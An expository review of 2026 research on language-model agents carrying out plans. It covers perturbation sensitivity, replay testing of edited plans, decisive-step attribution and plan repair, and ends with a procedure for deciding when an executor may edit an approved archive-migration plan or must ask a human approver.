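Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, tested this in a committee of five language-model agents that spent 20 rounds choosing among three designs for a national health system. They kept the plan and the prompt the same and disturbed the model's internal numbers at one chosen token. They first confirmed that a run without a disturbance repeated exactly, so any later difference must have come from the disturbance. (Exact repetition is possible when the computing conditions are also the same, which a shared server usually can't guarantee.)

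When the top two tokens had nearly equal scores, disturbing the internal state changed the text within ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%). When the top token had a large lead, the text changed in none of 2,560 trials. Some disturbances were as large as the internal state itself, but the pattern remained when the two largest sizes were excluded, with changes in 142 of 3,840 near-tie trials and none of 1,920 large-lead trials. Disturbances that pushed the two scores together changed the text in 43.3% of trials, compared with 2.5% for those that pushed them apart.

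Shimao and Khern-am-nuai then let the committee continue after 15 of the changes at near-ties. The wording stayed different in all 15 cases, but the agents' preferences or decision changed in only four, and the final decision differed in three of those four. These cases show that a changed word can alter a decision but doesn't always. Because the researchers selected the cases, 3 in 15 isn't an estimate of how often it does.

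### Are these agents chaotic?

Bjarnason and colleagues describe a "butterfly effect", the popular name for sensitive dependence. An agent is chaotic in the technical sense only if very small differences grow exponentially during a run. Jaca and colleagues tried to measure this growth in one small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, at temperature zero. They made tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt, then measured the distances between the resulting runs, using both the model's internal states and numerical summaries of its sentences.

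In about 90% of the pairs, both runs first produced identical tokens, and the distance between their internal states could shrink, giving a negative exponent. Then the runs chose different tokens, and the distance jumped and soon stopped growing. An exponential curve generally fitted the data poorly, and Jaca and colleagues couldn't obtain a reliable Lyapunov exponent. The distances between sentences rose more smoothly, but the researchers attribute this to the way a sentence summary blends many tokens.

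They still interpret the jumps as a sign of chaos. In their account, texts form clusters by meaning, with little between them, and a run stays in one cluster until it suddenly moves to another. This account may well be true, but it isn't evidence of exponential growth, because jumps can occur in a process that isn't chaotic. The threshold rule earlier in this section also has clusters, one near 0 and one near 1. Differences within each cluster always shrink, but two numbers on opposite sides of 0.5 jump apart in one step.

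The exponent's definition is also hard to apply here, because it describes what happens to extremely small differences over a long time. In a run of fixed length, a small enough disturbance changes no token unless two candidates are exactly tied, so the text stays the same however sensitive the run is to larger disturbances.

Jaca and colleagues have good evidence that parts of the model can magnify a disturbance. In a single pass through the model's layers, the disturbance grew quickly at first, levelled off and then shrank in the last layers. They also varied how much of the preceding text the model could use, called its window. The runs diverged almost at once with a very short window and later with a long one. With a medium window, they never diverged, because the altered prompt dropped out of the window while the two texts were still identical, so no difference remained to carry forward.

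The available evidence supports calling language-model agents sensitive to small differences, but not chaotic in the technical sense. If errors grew at a steady rate, an approver could estimate how many steps remained before they became serious. With thresholds, an edit may have no effect for hundreds of steps and then change the result at a single step, so the approver has to look for the steps where the plan branches.

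### When interaction damps a difference

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that a difference can shrink, rather than grow, when agents react to each other. They varied the prompt by describing the same strategic personality in different formats. The agents then played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Each model played against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, and against another agent that used the same model.

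With GPT-5.2, changing the format altered the cooperation rate by an average of 27.1 percentage points against the fixed strategies and by 75.2 points when two agents played each other. The effect also grew for Claude Haiku 4.5 (by 46.2 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (by 28.7 points), but it shrank for DeepSeek-V3.2 (by 8.8 points).

The growth may occur because two agents can each retaliate when betrayed, while an opponent that always cooperates never does. But the two agents in each game were matched, so both used the new format, and part of the increase may come from changing two players instead of one.

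Ye and colleagues changed the format of the personalities in a simulated social network of 100 agents. GPT-5.2 agents still chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time but replied to or shared posts from the same target only 55.1% of the time, and the final network was less divided by opinion. The same change made no statistically significant difference to that division with Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek. Ye and colleagues caution that their data don't prove the different choices of target caused the change in the network.

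A company that adds a second agent to review an executor's work therefore can't assume the reviewer will correct small errors, because it may build on them instead. Which of these happened depended on the model, so the company has to test the particular executor-reviewer pair it intends to use.

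## Testing an edited plan by replay and simulation

An approver who can't tell from two written plans what an edit will do can run both and compare the results. Replay makes the comparison fair. The approver restores the situation before a step, changes that step, and lets the executor run the rest again:

1. Restore the state just before the edited step, in a simulator or on a copy of the real system. For a swap, this is the state before the earlier of the two steps.
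2. Keep everything earlier the same, including the messages and results that the executor has already seen.
3. Run the rest of the original plan from that state many times.
4. Run the rest of the edited plan from the same state equally often.
5. Compare how often each outcome occurs and how bad the worst ones are.

The record of the original run can't replace step 3, because an executor that starts again from the same state may act differently by chance. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restored failed runs of language-model agents at random steps and repeated the agent's own action there. The agents then succeeded 27.7% of the time, even though nothing had been changed. A tester who had edited the plan and skipped step 3 would have credited such successes to the edit.

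Keeping the past fixed can also hide the danger. In the archive plan, the check and the deletion come after the copying step, so the restored state already contains the copy. If that copy is good, both orders succeed in every replay, and the approver learns nothing about what happens when the copy is bad. The approver therefore has to restore several different states, including one with a copy known to be bad.

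### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the original plan succeeds 90% of the time and the edited one 60%. With one run of each, the edited plan looks worse 36% of the time, the same 58% of the time, and better 6% of the time. About 30 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 runs of each.

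Rare harm needs many more. If each run causes the harm with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Expected loss at that rate, for a €1 million archive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | €950,000 |
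| 10 | 26% | €259,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | €95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | €9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | €1,000 |

After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. If one copy in a thousand is bad, 300 runs that each use a fresh copy have a 74% chance of including no bad copy, in which case the dangerous swap will pass the test.

Creating the fault on purpose is much quicker. One run with a bad copy shows that the swapped plan loses the archive, and the company's storage records may show how often copies are bad. But someone has to think of the fault first, whereas ordinary runs can reveal problems nobody expected.

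### The decisive step of a failed run

Researchers also use replay in the other direction, to find out which action made a run fail. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, give a common definition. A step is a decisive error if replacing its action with a correct one, while keeping the earlier steps the same and running the system on from there, turns the failure into a success. The decisive step is the earliest one:

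t* = min {t : correcting step t alone turns failure into success}

Changing only the decisive step can turn a failed run into a successful one, but changing a different step may also fix the run. In an example from Canale and Soulis, an agent skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. The decisive step is step 5, where reading the policy would rescue the run, although refunding the right amount at step 40 would rescue it too.

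The definition in *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the rest of the run goes correctly after the correction, while Canale and Soulis's definition lets the same agent continue with its usual faults. An approver needs the second definition, because the same agent will carry out the edited plan.

Some failures have no decisive step because they need two corrections. Suppose the executor points the catalogue to the wrong folder and also sends the notice to the wrong department. Correcting either action alone leaves the run a failure, although both actions mattered. (In a replay, correcting the catalogue may seem to be enough if the executor happens to send the notice correctly the second time.)

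The definition also falls short when harm requires both mistakes. If the copy is bad and the check opens the wrong file, correcting either mistake would save the archive, but only the copying step counts as decisive because it comes first. Testing edits one at a time can also miss edits that cause harm only in combination. For example, deleting before checking may be harmless if a backup exists, and so may dropping the backup if the check comes first, but making both edits can lose the archive.

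*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) offers a way to divide responsibility between steps. The program has the model choose again at one step, without supplying a correct action, and continues the run from there. It repeats this many times and reports how often the outcome is bad, with a confidence interval. However, every later step also runs again, which makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose only the second of three steps matters, and it goes wrong 30% of the time. Replaying a failed run from step 1 or step 2 lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, because both replays repeat step 2. Replaying from step 3 leaves the rate at 100%. Shah therefore picks the latest step with a clear effect, which here is step 2.

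Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, when harm requires two mistakes. In one test, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and each step went wrong 30% of the time.

| Mistakes kept in place | Chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| One | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Keeping a given mistake adds 0.21 to the chance if the other step can vary, and 0.70 if the other mistake is also in place. The average, 0.455, is that step's share. The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about zero for a third step that didn't matter. These results show that the calculation works when the answer is known, but Shah tested it only on small artificial models, and the demonstrations with agents used simulated tools without real side effects.

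### Replacing one action in 62 failed runs

Canale and Soulis give the best evidence of what replacing one action can do. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, adjust stock and write to customers. A program compares the final records with the correct result, down to the cent. The test used 62 failed runs of 33 to 152 steps, all by small language models. The researchers included only stable failures, in which the agent succeeded at most once in five restarts.

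Each of 13 models received the full record of every run, including the fact that it had failed, and proposed one replacement action at one step. The researchers restored the state before that step and let the original agent continue, five times with the replacement and five times with its own action. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

Grok 4.7 scored highest. Its replacement actions raised the agents' success rate from about 5% to 56%, a gain of 51.3 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, with a gain of 32.3 points, though it gained 47.4 when it could reason for longer. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better. The large gains still show that one well-chosen action can often make a run succeed when it would otherwise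 almost always fail.

Five of the runs were not repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes. That is plausible, but 13 unsuccessful proposals don't rule out a single action that would have worked.

In one 44-step run, the agent issued the right refunds but failed to send the customer a complete e-mail. The table shows the results of four of the proposed replacements.

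| Replacement | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the agent's own action |
|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a complete e-mail | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up one order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The last two rows show how much the outcome depends on the details of a substitution. Looking up a different order at the same step rescued fewer runs. Changing the refund, one step before the real mistake, left no successful runs, because the original amount was right and the agent could not reverse a refund. With the original refund, the agent succeeded three times, presumably because it wrote the e-mail again and sometimes got it right. Five runs are too few for the difference between zero and three successes to be statistically significant, but the irreversible refund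 explains the result.

### Adding one error to a successful run

An approver usually wants to know whether changing one action could break a working plan. *Who&When Pro* (2026) comes closer to this question. Its pipeline replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, then injects a single failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step, based on 26 benchmarks. These runs are strong evidence that one wrong action can spoil a run that had been going well. However, a collection of failed runs doesn't show how often an injected error does no harm.

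The number of runs also overstates the independent evidence. *CatchBench* (2026), a test of when a failure becomes detectable, left this collection out, partly because several injections can share the same beginning, so they can't count as independent. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the injected errors contain surface cues that can reveal the faulty step. On another collection, a simple classifier matched GPT-4.1 only because it did better on injected errors; it did worse on natural failures. An approver who tests a plan with artificial faults should therefore also try faults that have occurred in practice.

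### Finding the step by reading the log

Replay takes a lot of resources, so it would help if a model could find the decisive step just by reading the record of a run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) shows that high scores on this task can be meaningless. On three sets of simulated customer-service runs, a rule that always names the last step, without reading the record, was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. In most of these failures the agent gave up, and the labels by convention mark the point where it did, usually at the end.

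Naagarajan and Streif then used replay to look for an action after which the correct remaining actions could no longer reach the goal. They found one in 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). On failures with such an action, the last-step rule did little better than chance. The share of failures with such an action was 2.3% for retail tasks and 36.4% for airline tasks with the same agent, and 87.4% for telecom tasks with a different agent.

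This test detects dead ends, where an action has put the goal out of reach. That is a stricter criterion than whether one correction would rescue the run. An agent that stops too early, for example, may need only a different last action. The 11.1% is the share of failures that contained a dead end, and replacing one action might have repaired many of the others.

The last-step rule also did badly when Canale and Soulis scored repairs by replay. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points when it could choose any step and 28.1 when it had to choose the last one.

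Models that do read the log still often name the wrong step. Qi and colleagues gave seven models failed runs from seven sets of tasks. The models picked the same step as human annotators 20–31% of the time on average, and 7–17% of the time on coding runs that averaged about 120 steps. Qi and colleagues' own system, which tracks whether the agent later repairs each error, averaged 34%.

These scores are low partly because failed runs contain many mistakes that don't decide the outcome. In 50 failed runs, annotators found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run. The agent later repaired 61.9% of the errors other than the one critical error in each run. Another 31.4% persisted to the end, and 6.6% stayed uncorrected but affected nothing. A reader can see from a log that a step was wrong, but has to guess what would have happened if it had been right.

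Human labels are also an imperfect standard, because two people can reasonably choose different steps. *AgenTracer* instead used replay and injected faults to create labels, then trained a small model on them to find errors in new logs. This could make log reading more accurate while still using little compute. *Verifying the Verifiers* let its judges run code and tests in a safe environment. The best judge came close to human agreement on whether the agent or the task was at fault, but the benefit of running code depended on the model.

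An approver has to judge an edit before knowing how the run will end, which can be harder than explaining a failure afterwards. Canale and Soulis also let models watch a run and replace one action just before it took effect. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol gained 30.6 points this way and 45.2 when it read the finished log. While watching, it often intervened early by making the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterwards. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two roles.

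### Changing whole phases of a coding plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, ran the largest of these experiments on edited plans. They collected 21,120 runs in which an agent tried to fix real software bugs, using four language models. The standard plan had four phases:

1. Navigation: find the relevant code.
2. Reproduction: write a test that makes the bug appear.
3. Patching: change the code.
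4. Validation: test the change.

The agents worked with this plan and seven variations of it. The main comparison used 497 tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The table shows how each change affected the number of tasks the agents solved.

| Change to the standard plan | GPT-5 mini | Devstral-small | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole plan | small fall | small fall | substantial fall | largest fall |
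| Remove reproduction | notable fall | notable fall | fall | larger fall |
| Remove validation | large fall | smaller fall than without reproduction | slight fall | lowest success of the four models |
| Run existing tests at the start and end | small fall | small fall | larger fall | very low success |
| Add a summary before finishing | little change | little change | little change | substantial fall |
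| Patch before reproducing the bug | moderate fall | moderate fall | slight rise (191 to 196 tasks) | not discussed |
| Repeat the plan every five steps | rise | rise | rise | rise |

The same edit could help one model and harm another. DeepSeek-V3 tended to skip reproduction, so postponing it did little harm. Devstral-small relied on reproduction and often did it before patching even when the plan put it afterwards. Removing a phase could also affect a model that rarely carried it out. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan can be worse than no plan.

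With DeepSeek-R1, 413 runs with the summary edit included repeated failures to call tools in the right format, even though the summary comes after the repair and should have been the safest edit. The same problem affected 349 runs when the plan left out reproduction. These drops show that changing an instruction can disrupt an executor for reasons that have little to do with the step itself, so they don't measure the value of a summary or a reproduction test.

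Chance explains some of the smaller changes. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and found statistically significant differences between the runs. Depending on the model, 19% to 42% of tasks had inconsistent results across the three runs. When the researchers kept only the tasks with consistent results, DeepSeek-V3's small gain from the reordered plan disappeared, with its success rate going from 38.3% to 38%. They also attribute the small drops after adding existing tests to chance.

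Chance also accounts for many of the tasks that agents seemed to solve only without a plan. There were 96 of these across the four models, and only 31 remained after the same filter. Some of those may also be due to chance. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail it three times in a row about half the time, so a later success may have nothing to do with the plan. A fourth run of the unchanged plan would show how often this happens.

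The larger differences remained after filtering, so the experiment is good evidence that removing or moving a phase can change how well an agent works, and that the effect depends on the agent. But it can't show what replacing one action in an approved plan will do. Each phase can contain many actions, and each edit changed the instructions from the start, so the runs could differ before they reached the edited phase. The agents also didn't have to follow the plans. When Devstral-small reproduced the bug first despite the new order, the result measured the effect of giving an instruction rather than following it. An executor that must follow the plan could do better or worse. A failed patch in a test environment can also be thrown away, so these success rates aren't evidence about permanent loss.

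### How tests can mislead

A simulator can't reveal harm to something it leaves out. If it contains only the archive, wiping the old storage looks as safe as deleting one file. If it doesn't include the nightly backup program, taking two locks in the wrong order never causes a deadlock in the simulation. A proof that a swap is harmless has the same limitation. Before running a test, the approver should list the other programs, accounts and people that the edited step can affect, and check that the simulator includes them.

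The choice of model used to simulate a person can also change a test's result. Naagarajan and Streif tested a program that tried to detect failed runs from their text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when another model did. Tests of a plan that involves customers should therefore use more than one kind of simulated customer.

Imperfect restoration is harder to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed program in place of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. When they restored a state five times, the five copies always agreed with each other, but they behaved differently from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools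 failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The saved states left out the run's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the restored copies didn't continue from the same point as the live run. Saving that position removed every difference. Comparing the restored copies only with each other wouldn't have revealed the fault, and neither would comparing final results, which were the same in every case.

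Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames a failure on something earlier in a run should run the alternative and report how closely the restored state matched the original. None of the earlier replay methods they reviewed reported this. Canale and Soulis do part of it by repeating every recorded action and confirming that each result is identical before they change anything. An approver who compares many runs of two plans doesn't need the random events to match exactly, as long as each is as likely in the test as in the real system.

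Some systems can't be restored to an earlier state. A replay can't unsend an e-mail, take back a payment from another company's account or return a busy website to its state at noon. Testing with simulated services is safe, but doesn't show how the real ones would respond. The provider of an online language model may also change it between the test and the real run. Trying the edited plan on a few replaceable files tests it on the real system, although a small trial won't fill the disk or hold locks for as long as a run on the full archive would.

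## Deciding whether an executor may make the edit

Work would often stop if a person had to approve every edit, but the original approval would mean little if the executor could approve its own edits. A company therefore needs a rule for which edits the executor may make alone. It could allow any edit below a certain plan distance, allow any edit that keeps the promises made to other people, or verify the whole plan again after each edit. Most research behind the first two rules is about how a planner should choose a new plan after a surprise, but the arguments also apply to what an executor may do without asking.

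### Allowing edits below a distance limit

The argument for a distance limit is that people rely on plans being predictable. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) explains that Fox and colleagues called a new plan's similarity to the old one "stability", by analogy with a term from control theory. According to *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, by Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, Fox and colleagues argued that a stable plan is easier for human observers to follow and puts less strain on the system that carries it out. Saetti and Scala add that stability matters most when people have already put considerable effort into validating a plan.

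In a 2006 experiment, Fox and colleagues compared replanning from scratch with repairing a plan that no longer fits, using a repair method based on the planner LPG. Tewari reports the main figures. On the DriverLog-Time delivery problems, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the first step of the original plan, while replanning changed 66.0%. These actions are due next, so changing them gives other people the least warning. Sometimes as little as 15–20% of the original plan survived replanning, and repair's advantage grew with the size of the problem. Repair could also be faster. The experiment is good evidence that repair keeps plans similar, but it measured only similarity and speed, so the claim that similarity is valuable rests on argument.

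Later methods find the valid plan closest to the original. Saetti and Scala built 666 test problems by carrying out one, two or five random actions before a known plan began, so that the plan might no longer work. On 318 of these, they compared finding the closest valid plan with finding an optimal new one. A simple search method found the closest plan for 234 problems and an optimal one for 125. Delfi1, a more sophisticated planner, found the closest plan for 229 and an optimal one for 243. The closest plans were much nearer to the original than the optimal ones were. In a set of farming problems, for example, Delfi1's closest plans were at an average distance of about 6, compared with 30 for its optimal plans. Planners that don't guarantee the closest plan were less dependable. On one kind of problem, a planner called Lama returned repairs that were on average almost twice as far from the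 original as its new plans.

The plan closest to the original isn't always the best one. In *Optimally stable plan repair* (Saetti and Scala, 2025), an agent walking across a grid to fetch a key finds a wall in its way. It can take a new route of 6 moves, at a distance of 11 from the old plan, or go back and rejoin the old route in 8 moves, at a distance of 7. Larger changes can also succeed more often. Tewari cites a 2026 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues in which agents revised travel itineraries after disruptions. Repair kept 86–92% of an itinerary and replanning kept 57–65%, but replanning with the strongest model succeeded more often when several disruptions occurred together.

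A distance limit allows small edits that do great harm, such as deleting the original before checking the copy. It also blocks large edits that do no harm, such as using the second of two identical trucks for a delivery. If the executor measures each edit against the latest version instead of the approved one, ten permitted replacements can change every step of a ten-step plan.

The rule's great advantage is its cost. A program can compute the distance almost instantly, and reviewers see only the edits above the limit.

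### Keeping promises instead of wording

Cushing and Kambhampati think similarity is the wrong aim. In *Replanning: a New Perspective* (ICAPS Poster Session, 2005), they call it "a crude heuristic" for keeping commitments. A commitment arises when other people learn of a plan and start to depend on part of it.

In one of their examples, Romeo plans to drive to Los Angeles for a conference and arranges to meet his friend Bob there. Then the conference hotel burns down. A program that preserves the old plan still sends Romeo to Los Angeles, which is useful if he has promised to meet Bob, but it would send him there even if he had promised nothing.

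In another example, Romeo has planned a walking tour and has to meet Bob at the California Science Center at noon, but he has forgotten his comfortable shoes and won't walk more than 500 metres to any one place. If none of the tour's other stops is that close to the centre, he can keep his commitment to Bob only by changing the plan for getting there and leaving. Cushing and Kambhampati therefore make each commitment a soft goal, which a new plan may miss, with a stated penalty for missing it.

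*The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* tested whether making a new plan similar to the old one also keeps the old plan's commitments. The researchers generated 48 warehouse problems in which packages fell off vehicles and vehicles broke down. One planner then looked for a new plan in three ways: from scratch, keeping as many of the old actions as possible, or keeping as many commitments as possible. The plans made to keep old actions generally broke the most commitments. Finding them also took far longer than planning from scratch, even on small problems.

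The researchers suggest two reasons. Even the most similar plan has to change something, and the changed actions may be the ones that others depended on. And because the situation has changed, actions that stay in the plan may no longer keep a commitment.

The experiment shows that the two aims can conflict, but it is weaker evidence about real promises. The commitments came automatically from the old plan and included details such as which forklift held which package. Each one carried the same penalty, although a customer who cares whether a package arrives probably doesn't care which forklift lifted it.

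A commitment rule allows any harm that no recorded promise covers. Suppose the company has promised that readers can find the archive by Friday and that all users will be told about the move. An executor that assumes copying always works would conclude that deleting before checking keeps both promises. The rule also needlessly blocks edits that break outdated promises. If Bob has cancelled his appointment without telling Romeo's program, the program will still block edits that conflict with it.

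Comparing an edit with a list of promises is quick, but someone has to keep the list current and decide how much each promise matters. If that means asking five departments, it could take days.

### Verifying every edited plan again

The simplest rule is to verify every edited plan from the beginning, because even a small edit produces a version that the reviewer has not approved. This rule needs no distance limit or list of promises, and it should catch any problem that the first review would have caught.

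Planetary rovers are a good case for this rule. Talamadupula and colleagues explain that a changed rover plan must satisfy mission controllers on Earth and pass mechanical and electrical checks on board. Nobody can go and rescue a rover after a bad edit. But opportunities to communicate are limited, so even a good edit may have to wait.

In an office, the main drawback of review is the time it takes. If an executor proposes 40 edits a week and each review takes half an hour, reviewers spend 20 hours a week on them. Waiting can also make an edit more dangerous. Suppose the archive's copy passes its check and the executor then waits a day for a reviewer. Another program could damage the copy in that time, a risk estimated earlier at about €100 an hour, so the wait adds about €2,400 to the expected loss unless the executor repeats the check.

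Verifying every edit still lets some harmful ones through. A second review by the same model misses the same problems, and a program that tests only whether a plan is valid will accept one that deletes before checking, no matter how often it runs. A person might notice the danger, but someone who has just approved 39 harmless edits may not read the fortieth carefully. Verifying every edit also delays all the harmless ones, though it doesn't permanently block any.

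### Putting a price on changing the plan

Tewari's 2026 model offers a compromise between allowing changes freely and forbidding them. It charges a price, σ, for each unit of plan distance. The price stands for the trouble a change causes to people who supervise the plan, coordinate with it or have made arrangements around it. After a disruption, the agent compares three values:

value of repairing = V − Δ − c_R − σD_R

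value of replanning = V − c_P − σD_P

value of abandoning the goal = W

V is the value of the best plan still available, and Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is. The costs of producing the two new plans are c_R and c_P, and their distances from the old plan are D_R and D_P. If the repaired plan is closer to the old one, repairing is at least as good as replanning when

σ ≥ (Δ + c_R − c_P) / (D_P − D_R)

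Suppose the new storage goes offline halfway through the archive plan. A repair costs €20 to work out, changes two actions, and leaves the company paying €300 more for storage. A fresh plan costs €10 to work out and changes twelve actions. The threshold is (300 + 20 − 10) / (12 − 2), or €31 per additional changed action. If each change causes other people €50 worth of trouble, the company should keep the repaired plan, even though that plan costs more before counting the trouble. If each change causes €20 worth, the company should replan.

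The model assumes that more extensive damage makes a repair take more effort, lowers its quality and moves it further from the old plan. It also assumes that a repair never changes more than replanning would, and that each unit of distance from the old plan adds the same penalty. Tewari acknowledges that real changes often also carry a fixed penalty, such as a review that takes an hour however small the change is. Repairing and replanning both require that hour, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, but it does strengthen the case for continuing with a slightly flawed plan that still works.

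In Tewari's analysis, c_P approaches zero as language models make new plans easier to produce. If changing plans also carries no penalty, an agent that cares only about its own plan does best to replan after every disturbance. The only reason left to keep a plan is then the disruption that changing it would cause others. This seems right given the assumptions, and it suggests that plan changes may become more frequent unless a company deliberately discourages them.

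The evidence is theoretical. A numerical checker found no errors in the mathematical claims, but Tewari didn't run experiments with deployed agents or estimate σ from data. Tewari works for an investment firm that focuses on AI, and the paper discloses a possible financial interest.

The main limitation of using σ to decide whether an executor may make an edit is that it measures disruption to other people but not harm from the edit itself. Because Tewari's distance ignores order, deleting before checking adds nothing to it, and wiping the old storage adds the same amount as moving the original to tape.

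Even if Δ included the expected harm, someone would have to measure it, and Tewari says that requires occasionally running both a repair and a fresh plan on the same disruption. Nobody should do that with the only good version of an archive. A company could reasonably use the price to discourage needless edits, but it needs another safeguard against dangerous ones.

### An order of decision

An approver can combine the strengths of these rules by stating in advance what every version of the plan must achieve or avoid. For the archive, the approved properties might be:

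- The executor deletes the original only after the copy has passed a check that catches at least 95% of bad copies.
- At the end, readers can open a verified copy through the catalogue, and the old space is free.
- At the end, all users know about the move.
- The plan doesn't change other programs' files.

The executor then handles each proposed edit as follows:

1. **Prove.** Accept the edit if a proof shows that every approved property still holds. If the edit touches an irreversible step, a check or a shared resource, this applies only if the properties cover that step or resource.
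2. **Recheck.** If there is no such proof but the model covers everything that matters, run the edited plan through the model from the first state that changes.
3. **Test.** If the model leaves out something that matters, test the edit in a simulator, on a copy of the system or on replaceable files.
4. **Ask.** If an edit that passes step 2 or 3 touches an irreversible step, a check or a shared resource, send the results to a person and wait for approval. Otherwise, accept it.

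An edit touches a step if it replaces, removes or moves that step. If an edit breaks an approved property at any stage, the executor keeps to the approved plan. Only the approver can waive a property.

The proof comes first because it is quick and needs nobody's time. The swap test, for example, can settle many reorderings at once. But a harmful edit can pass the proof when the list of properties is incomplete. If the archive's list lacked the fourth property, the executor could replace the deletion with a command that wipes the old storage. The proof would succeed, because the copy has passed its check and the space is free at the end, but other programs would lose their files.

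Rechecking can start at the first changed state because the two versions are identical before it. If an edit swaps steps 600 and 601 of a 1,000-step plan, the first 599 steps don't need rechecking. If both orders lead to the same state after step 601, and that state records which checks have passed, rechecking can stop there.

The recheck can fail if the model leaves out the reason for the edit. In another example from Cushing and Kambhampati, Romeo's car won't start. His location and goal haven't changed, so the plan to drive is still valid in a model that records only those facts. They solve this by changing the model's description of driving so that trying to use that car has no effect. An executor should likewise add whatever went wrong to the model before it rechecks an edit.

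A test can reveal effects that the model omits, but it takes time. Tewari shows that measuring the damage before choosing a response is worthwhile only if the result could change the choice, and the same holds for testing an edit. Suppose an edit has a 10% chance of doing harm, which would cost €2,000, and otherwise saves €400. Making the edit without a test gains 0.9 × €400 − 0.1 × €2,000 = €160 on average. A perfect test would let the executor skip the edit when it would do harm, raising the average gain to €360, so the test is worth up to €200.

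A rare fault may not occur even in hundreds of trial runs, so passing a test isn't enough for an edit that touches the deletion.

The last step involves a person because a mistake in an irreversible action can't be undone, a weakened check can hide other mistakes, and changing a shared resource affects people who never agreed to the plan. The approver may also know something that is missing from the model. The request should describe the consequence of the edit as well as the change of order, for example, "For an hour, the company will have no verified version of the archive."

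The approver may also fail to answer in time. Waiting is usually the safest default, but it can do damage, for example when a disk is filling up. The approver should decide in advance where the executor can safely pause and what it may do to gain time, such as deleting temporary files.

### Five edits to the archive plan

The table compares this procedure with a rule that allows one single-step edit. Both rules judge each edit separately against the approved plan.

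| Edit | Single-step edits | Limit of one edit | Decision procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the original before checking the copy | 1 | allow | refuse |
| Update the catalogue before deleting the original | 1 | allow | allow |
| Use a different storage server | 3 | refuse | test, then ask |
| Use a faster but weaker check | 1 | allow | test, then refuse unless the approver accepts the risk |
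| Leave out the notice to users | 1 | allow | refuse |

**Delete before check.** A recheck from the state after copying shows that deleting next would break the first property, so the executor keeps the approved order. If the nearly full disk is causing serious trouble, the executor can ask the approver to waive the property. By the earlier figures, the approver would be accepting an expected loss of €10,000 instead of €500. If nobody had listed the first property, a proof from the model alone would reveal no problem, but the executor would still have to ask because no property would cover the check.

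**Catalogue before delete.** The swap test shows that both orders end in the same state. The deletion still comes after the check, and no other program's files change. The properties cover both the deletion and the catalogue, so the executor can make this edit without asking. The one-edit limit also allows it, but only because that limit counts a swap as one edit. Edit distance counts a swap as two operations, so a limit of one operation would rule it out.

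Suppose the planned storage server is down and the executor wants to use another. It has to change the server's name in the copying, checking and catalogue update steps. Under the one-edit limit, the executor can't make all three changes, even though the resulting plan would work, but it could change the copying step alone. The plan would then check the wrong server and stop.

The model doesn't include who can open files on the new server or whether it has backups, so the executor tests both with a few replaceable files. It opens them from an ordinary reader's account and restores one from a backup. Other teams use the server too, so the executor then asks a person whether there is enough space and whether the company may keep these records there. If the company often has to switch servers, the approver can add a list of acceptable ones to the properties, and a proof may be enough next time.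 Saetti and Scala suggest something similar for distance, with a method that looks for a new plan close to any one of several that experts have validated.

Suppose the executor wants to replace the hour-long check, which catches 95% of bad copies, with the quick comparison mentioned earlier, which takes a minute and catches 60%. The model treats the two as interchangeable because both produce the fact "copy verified". But the first property requires a 95% catch rate, which the model doesn't record, so the executor has to test the new check.

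Twenty deliberately damaged copies would be enough to tell the two checks apart. The full check should catch about 19 and the quick one about 12. If the quick check catches 60% of damaged copies on average, it would catch 19 or more out of 20 only about once in 2,000 tests. The damage has to resemble what happens in real copying, or the result may mean little.

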